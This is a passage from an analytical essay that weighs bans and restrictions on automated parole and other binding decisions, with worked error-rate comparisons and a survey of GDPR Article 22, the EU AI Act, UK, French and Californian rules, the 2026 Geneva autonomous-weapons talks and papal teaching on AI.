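The lower rate of extra mistakes per human decision may not be real, however. A board would also reach an 8% error rate if its members copied the machine in two-thirds of cases and ignored it in the rest. The ban would then secure only about 3,300 human decisions and cause 100 extra mistakes, which is again one for every 33. The rate falls only if the members use the advice to improve their own judgment.

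Legal systems already give up some accuracy for other values. American courts, for example, often exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally, although this lets some guilty people go free. So accepting some mistakes for the sake of legitimacy isn't absurd. But excluding evidence mostly helps the person on trial, whereas some of the mistakes under a ban on AI parole decisions would keep people in prison.

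How much harm a ban would do also depends on what kind of mistakes the machine makes. The Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) reports a criticism that COMPAS is more likely to lead to jailing someone who would not have reoffended than to releasing someone who commits another crime. Suppose the board's 1,000 mistakes include 500 wrong refusals and 500 wrong releases, while the machine makes 550 wrong refusals and 150 wrong releases. The machine does less harm overall as long as a wrong refusal is less than seven times as bad as a wrong release. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied that ratio to parole would prefer the board.

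Mistakes shared by every copy of a system could change the calculation even more. If 20 prison systems, each with 10,000 hearings a year, used copies of the same machine, and a bad update raised its error rate to 30% for a year, the copies would make 60,000 wrong decisions that year, compared with 20,000 for human boards. If this happened one year in ten, the machine's average error rate would be 9.3%, and a full ban would lead to an average of only 70 extra mistakes a year in each prison system, instead of the 300 expected without bad updates. If it happened one year in seven, the machine would make more mistakes than the board on average.

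Using 20 different machines would not improve the average if each failed just as often, but they probably wouldn't all fail in the same year. Officials could also notice that one machine was refusing far more prisoners than the others. A single system has the advantage that one correction fixes every copy. If officials found the bad update within six weeks, the machine would still make slightly fewer mistakes that year than the board. But they could easily take longer, because wrong refusals are hard to detect.

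### Which decisions a ban would cover

A ban on machines making moral decisions could cover far more than its supporters intend. *Animal-friendly robots* (2018) describes prototypes from the FHNW University in Switzerland, including a robot vacuum cleaner designed to spare ladybirds. Designers can give such machines a decision tree annotated with ethical assumptions about animals. The vacuum cleaner therefore carries out a very simple moral decision, and hardly anyone would want to ban it.

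A ban limited to binding decisions wouldn't cover the vacuum cleaner, because it doesn't change anyone's rights, duties or exposure to force. But it would still cover some machines that many people want. Formosa and Ryan describe a self-driving car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller number. This is a crude moral judgment, and it takes effect before anyone can review it. Legislators would probably have to exempt emergencies, and then prevent agencies from creating emergencies by employing too few people.

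According to The Conversation, campaigners against autonomous weapons asked in their open letter for a ban only on offensive weapons, so it did not cover the Phalanx, a defensive gun system on Australian naval ships. The article also warns about a sentry robot that can kill people up to four kilometers away without human intervention. A government could call that robot defensive too, since it guards a border. If the objection is to machines deciding to kill people, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but not on those that target incoming missiles, would fit it better than a ban on offensive weapons.

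A ban can work despite borderline cases, because courts deal with vague terms like "reckless driving" all the time. Still, borderline cases are a reason for a ban to name the decisions it covers. A legislature that wrote "release from prison" into its statute would avoid most of the argument about what makes a decision moral.

### Five ways to restrict machine decisions

A legislature has several options besides a total ban. The table shows how many additional wrong parole decisions each would produce per year, compared with letting the machine decide alone.

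| Design | Extra wrong decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 300, or 100 with machine advice | The board |
| Ban by domain | The same if it covers parole, otherwise none | The board, if it covers parole |
| Right to refuse | 60 if a fifth of prisoners choose the board | The board or the machine, as the prisoner chooses |
| Human veto | 185 with a fairly weak reviewer | The machine, unless an official overrules it |
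| Moratorium | 300, or 100 with machine advice, until it ends | The board, for now |

**A total ban** is the only one of these designs that fits an absolute constraint on machines making binding moral decisions. Anyone who thinks benefits can outweigh the objection could justify a total ban only by showing that they never do, from parole hearings to disputes over parking fines. That seems unlikely because the stakes vary so much.

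**A ban by domain** fits the way many people talk about the problem. Village, an Irish magazine, reports a discussion in which one participant contrasted a £500 dispute over a used car with decisions about prison or taking children into care. People wanted a human to make the more serious decisions "as a matter of principle". But mistakes also do the most harm when the stakes are high. Even if having a human decide is worth 3% of the harm of a mistake about a car, it may not be worth 3% of the harm of a year in prison. Supporters of a ban by domain need to argue that the value of a human decision grows at least as fast as the harm of a mistake.

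**A right to refuse** lets prisoners decide how much a human hearing matters to them. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chose the board, it would make 200 mistakes in their cases, compared with the machine's 140. Prisoners who chose whichever was more lenient would shift some of the harm from mistakes onto the public. The state would also have to keep the board good and quick enough to be a real alternative. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Coglianese discusses, recommended such an opt-out only "where appropriate", which leaves open whether parole would qualify.

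**A human veto** may be the easiest design to adopt, but its value depends heavily on the reviewer. The figure of 185 comes from the earlier example of a reviewer who adds more mistakes than she corrects. That is still better than the unaided board's result, but the reviewer has made the final decision only in the sense that she could have intervened. This might satisfy someone who wants humans to keep control, but not someone who thinks each prisoner is owed human judgment.

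A moratorium makes the most sense when people don't yet know how accurate the machine is. Suppose people decide 10,000 cases a year and get 10% of them wrong, and there is a three-in-four chance that the machine's error rate is 7% and a one-in-four chance that it is 15%. If the state adopted the machine today and could never withdraw it, it would avoid an average of 100 mistakes a year, or 1,000 over ten years. If it first ran a two-year trial that revealed the true rate, and adopted the machine only if the rate was 7%, it would avoid an average of 1,800 over the same ten years.

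Waiting is better in this example because adoption is irreversible. If the state could adopt the machine immediately, learn the true rate within two years and then withdraw it if necessary, it would avoid 2,000 mistakes on average. The case for a moratorium is therefore strongest if the state plans to dismiss the board and would struggle to replace it. A real trial would reveal less than this one, though, especially about wrong refusals. Legislators should say in advance what evidence would end the moratorium and who would judge that evidence. Otherwise the moratorium may become permanent because nobody has a reason to reopen the question.

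### If someone builds a machine that qualifies

If a ban rests on something machines lack, it ends when somebody builds a machine that has it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this when they say that robots could be judges once they can be defendants. But if the law required judges to be capable of suffering, a company that wanted a contract to automate parole decisions would have a troubling commercial incentive to create a machine that could suffer.

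Formosa and Ryan agree that it would be wrong to treat a conscious machine with free will as a slave. They don't think this is a reason never to create one, since people may have children even though it would be wrong to enslave them. The comparison doesn't remove the worry about parole, because the supplier would be creating such a being to sell its work.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that developers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood". Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. At Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari also called for a global ban on AI legal personhood, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

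Denying AI systems legal personhood would wrong any system that deserved it, so the declaration's answer works only if developers also never make such a system. The law gives corporations legal personhood without supposing that they have minds. If it did the same for AI systems, a company might try to escape liability for harm by making its system legally responsible, which is a separate reason to withhold personhood. The declaration also says that AI must not serve as a liability shield.

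Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think artificial persons would most likely result from deliberate design, which makes the declaration's approach look feasible. But they argue that people can't choose whether to respect a person who already exists. If a developer broke the rule, or created a person by accident, refusing that person legal personhood would be unjust. They leave open whether anyone should create artificial persons at all.

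The declaration doesn't prohibit the parole machine. It says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and should be able to override those systems. A state could comply by voting to adopt the machine and keeping the power to overrule it. The declaration is stricter about superintelligence, which it calls on governments to prohibit until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Its rule against designing AI to deserve personhood has no such end point.

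In the poll published with the declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely American voters preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The options did not include a carefully tested machine under strict regulation, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept one for parole decisions.

The rule against designing AI that deserves personhood may also conflict with making machines better judges. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that language models understand a lot about morality but don't yet act on it consistently. Fixing that inconsistency is important for safety, but acting on a sense of justice is part of one of the two moral powers that they think make someone a person. Developers might be able to provide that power without the other, the capacity for a conception of the good. If they couldn't, a legislature that adopted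 the declaration's rule would have to accept a less reliable parole machine or keep the parole board.

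## Laws and treaties that reserve decisions to humans

Legislators have already reserved some decisions for people but have seldom mentioned morality. Most of their rules define the automated decisions they cover by their effects, such as being denied a loan or an operation, which avoids the argument about which decisions are moral.

### Article 22 of the EU's data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is close to a binding decision by an autonomous system. The rule applies whether or not the decision is a moral one, so it covers an automatic refusal of credit even if the software only compared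 the applicant's income with a threshold.

The article has three exceptions. An organization may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automation must include suitable safeguards, but the legislature chooses them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

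National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to court. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts were automated, and so fell under Article 22, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

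The GDPR would not cover the parole machine, because a separate EU directive governs the data that authorities use to investigate crimes and carry out sentences. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorizes them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A parliament could therefore authorize the parole machine by statute, and officials would have to review only the cases of prisoners who asked for human intervention. If the machine refused 6,000 prisoners and all of them requested it, the ministry would need staff for 6,000 reviews, but the directive sets no standard for their thoroughness.

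France has had a stricter rule since 1978. No court ruling that involves assessing someone's behavior may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For administrative and private decisions, the 1978 law prohibited such processing only as the *sole* basis. The rule for courts omitted that word, so a judge's signature would not make such a ruling lawful. French judges decide on parole, so the rule probably excludes the parole machine there, regardless of its error rate.

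### When a credit score counts as a decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by selling scores and leaving the decisions to its customers. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. If that was right, she couldn't get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA didn't have to give her one and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

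The Court of Justice of the EU rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it binds companies even if nobody invokes the right. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether national law provided one.

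The Court did not define "strongly". The German judges had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, but frequent agreement can't be the only test, because even a careful reviewer would rarely overrule an accurate system. The test would also have to include whether the bank's staff ever looked for a reason to depart from the score, and what happened to them if they did.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

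In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. It would also have widened the exception for automated decisions "necessary" for a contract. Regulators have doubted that automation is necessary when a less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, the exception would have applied even if a person could make the decision, so a lender with 100 loan officers could have automated every refusal.

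National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted parts of the package. A draft of their first compromise dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A revised draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is less reassuring. Its preamble again describes Article 22 as a right, but it seems to still let a company automate a contract decision that a human could also make. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

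On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. Negotiations on a final text can start only when the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, October 22). Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 remains as legislators adopted it in 2016.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

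The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in arbitration and mediation. Software that only anonymizes rulings is exempt. Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it. Overseers must be able to watch for automation bias in themselves, which is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Someone affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

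The Act's preamble says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but none of the binding articles directly prohibits a machine from being the judge. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but a supervisor can't fine anyone for breaching the preamble alone. Constitutions may provide a stronger legal basis for requiring a human judge. Germany's Basic Law, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges, and lawyers there generally take this to mean human beings.

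Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A system may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts. According to the preamble, the presumption of innocence requires authorities to judge people on their actual behavior, a reason that would hold even if the predictions were always right. The ban would probably cover a parole system that used only age, postcode and temperament, but not one that used a prisoner's whole record.

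National authorities do most of the enforcement of the EU AI Act and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices. They may not interfere with judges as they decide cases. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, governments negotiating amendments to the Act proposed that national authorities keep supervising AI used by judicial authorities where the EU's AI Office would otherwise take over.

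Those amendments postponed the rules for courts. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Parliament voted on June 16 to move the date for this group of systems to December 2, 2027, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The Council adopted the change on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert. The reason was delays in technical standards, official guidance and the appointment of national authorities, which Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* mentions. A court that buys a drafting tool today therefore has to comply with data protection law, but not yet with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

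### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. They still cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". But a company no longer needs a contract, a statute or the person's consent before it automates such a decision. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

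The old prohibition still applies, with exceptions, to decisions that rely on sensitive data. An employer may let software reject applicants because of their exam results, but usually not because of their medical history. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a government could narrow or widen the rule without passing another act. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the rule and can fine companies up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. Separate provisions make similar changes for criminal justice bodies.

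In the EU, a company has to justify automating a decision, whereas in Britain the person affected usually has to object afterwards. If a British lender's system wrongly refuses 700 applicants a year and a tenth of them complain, a human reconsiders 70 of the refusals and the other 630 stand. Some applicants won't complain because they don't know the refusal was wrong.

### Denials of care in California

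California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

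This detail makes it harder to comply with the law by merely signing off on a decision. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim denied through a system that flagged claims for them. That is too little time to consider a patient's medical history.

The law has no exception for patients who consent or for software with a good record. Software may still approve treatment and help the doctor who decides. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the law. However, many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

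A parole system on the same pattern would let the machine release prisoners but not refuse them. If it recommended refusing 6,000 of the 10,000, the board would hear those cases, and the other 4,000 prisoners would go free without a person considering theirs. This pattern suits insurance better than parole because an unnecessary scan mostly costs money, while a prisoner released by mistake can kill a stranger, who would have as good a claim to human judgment as the prisoner.

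### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

None of these laws restricts weapons, and the AI Act expressly exempts military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states add new rules in protocols and decide by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto.

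Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026. They argued that the people who wrote the existing laws of war had not had automated targeting in mind. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service JURIST describes the 98 as states that either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

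The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Russia's argument about existing law has some merit, since commanders already have to distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon they use. But that law governs the results of an attack and the care taken in planning it, and doesn't clearly require a person to choose each target.

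*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording weakened, though Løvold plainly favors a treaty. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

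A group of government experts will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". He could not have got the objectors to accept a stronger text. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

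Midway through the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to keep force under meaningful human control. Afterwards it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, JURIST reported. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would allow others under limits on their targets, area and duration of use, with a human able to step in. The proposed ban on weapons that target people would apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

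### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

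The terms "involved" and "under control" are vague enough to fit almost any arrangement. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets is involved in the decision, and so is one who switches a weapon on and leaves. Neither government has accepted a duty that another state could enforce, and the United States was resisting binding rules in Geneva in the same month.

Earlier documents give a better idea of what the two governments mean. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and left officials to judge what is appropriate for each weapon. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. Very few armies would want such a weapon, and a weapon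 that chose its own targets accurately and could be switched off would be acceptable by this description.

### Magnifica Humanitas

On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is not legally binding on governments, but Catholic diplomats and bishops will cite it to many of them.

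On war, the encyclical calls for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on developing and using AI, to guarantee respect for human dignity and the sanctity of life. It accepts "self-defense in the strictest sense". David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, quotes these passages in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, and adds that Leo distrusts autonomous weapons because they make it easier to resort to war. That objection gets stronger as the weapons improve, since a government that expects to lose no soldiers and kill no civilians has less reason to avoid war.

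For civilian decisions, the encyclical calls for "public oversight" of data and technology, guided by the dignity of every person and not only by profit. It attributes injustice to systems as well as to individuals' wrong choices, because some systems produce inequality "almost automatically". A ministry could accept all of this and still use the parole machine if the public could inspect it and it treated prisoners fairly.

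Leo used stronger language when he presented the letter. He said it expresses the conviction that AI "needs to be disarmed", and he chose the word deliberately. According to the Holy See Press Office (2026), he spoke of autonomous weapons that people can hardly govern, and of algorithms that can block access to healthcare, jobs and security because of data "tainted by prejudice and injustice". Better data would address the complaint about algorithms, but it wouldn't give a voice to the people who, he said, have none when decisions are made.

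His predecessor, Pope Francis, had taken the stronger view, telling G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He said that a machine can make a technical choice between options, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum made much the same distinction but reversed the terms, calling what machines do "deciding" and what humans do "choosing."

### Which rules would stop a perfect machine

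None of the rules on civilian decisions exempts accurate systems, but they differ in what else could make a machine's decision lawful. A bank whose software never misjudged a borrower would still need a contract, a statute or consent under Article 22, and a California insurer whose software made no errors would still need a doctor to agree with its refusals.

| Rule | Could a system that makes no mistakes decide alone? |
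|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only with a contract that requires it, a statute or explicit consent |
| EU directive on criminal justice data | Only if a statute allows it and provides for human intervention |
| French rule on court rulings | No, if the ruling rests on an automated personality assessment |
| EU AI Act, on courts | The preamble opposes it, but no article directly forbids it |
| UK act of 2025 | Usually yes, with a right to contest the decision |
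| California's SB 1120 | It could approve care but not refuse it |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Yes, because it has no rule on autonomous weapons as such |

The history of Article 22 suggests that its drafters cared about who makes decisions. The article descends from a 1995 EU directive. In proposing that directive, the European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in important decisions about themselves. It also feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer and abdicate their own responsibility. Making computers more accurate would not address either concern, and might make officials more likely to defer to them.

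Yet the exceptions to Article 22 fit only authorization, one of the five conditions on which the argument for a ban could rest. A statute or a signed agreement can authorize a machine to decide, and EU law mostly treats that as enough. Such authorization can't give the machine moral understanding, a stake in the outcome or respect for the person it judges. Article 22 therefore supports the claim that accuracy alone doesn't give a machine the right to decide, but not the claim that nothing else could.

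Britain's rule focuses more on error. Its main protections let someone challenge a decision after the machine has made it, and they would be of little use if the machine were always right. Most of the AI Act's duties for courts, such as testing and data quality, also concern mistakes.

The reason for California's law is less clear. If its legislators had thought that only a doctor may judge medical need, they would have required one for approvals too. Since they let software approve care, they seem to have mainly feared that companies would wrongly refuse it to save money. But they could also have thought that a patient is owed a human explanation only when someone takes something away from her, which is close to Susienka's view of what judges owe defendants.

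The French rule comes closest to what supporters of a ban want. It applies regardless of error rates or consent, and it has remained in force through almost half a century of improvement in computers. But it covers only court rulings that assess behavior, and only processing that evaluates personality. A machine that decided parole by counting disciplinary offenses might fall outside the rule, even though it would take less account of the individual prisoner than one that evaluated personality.
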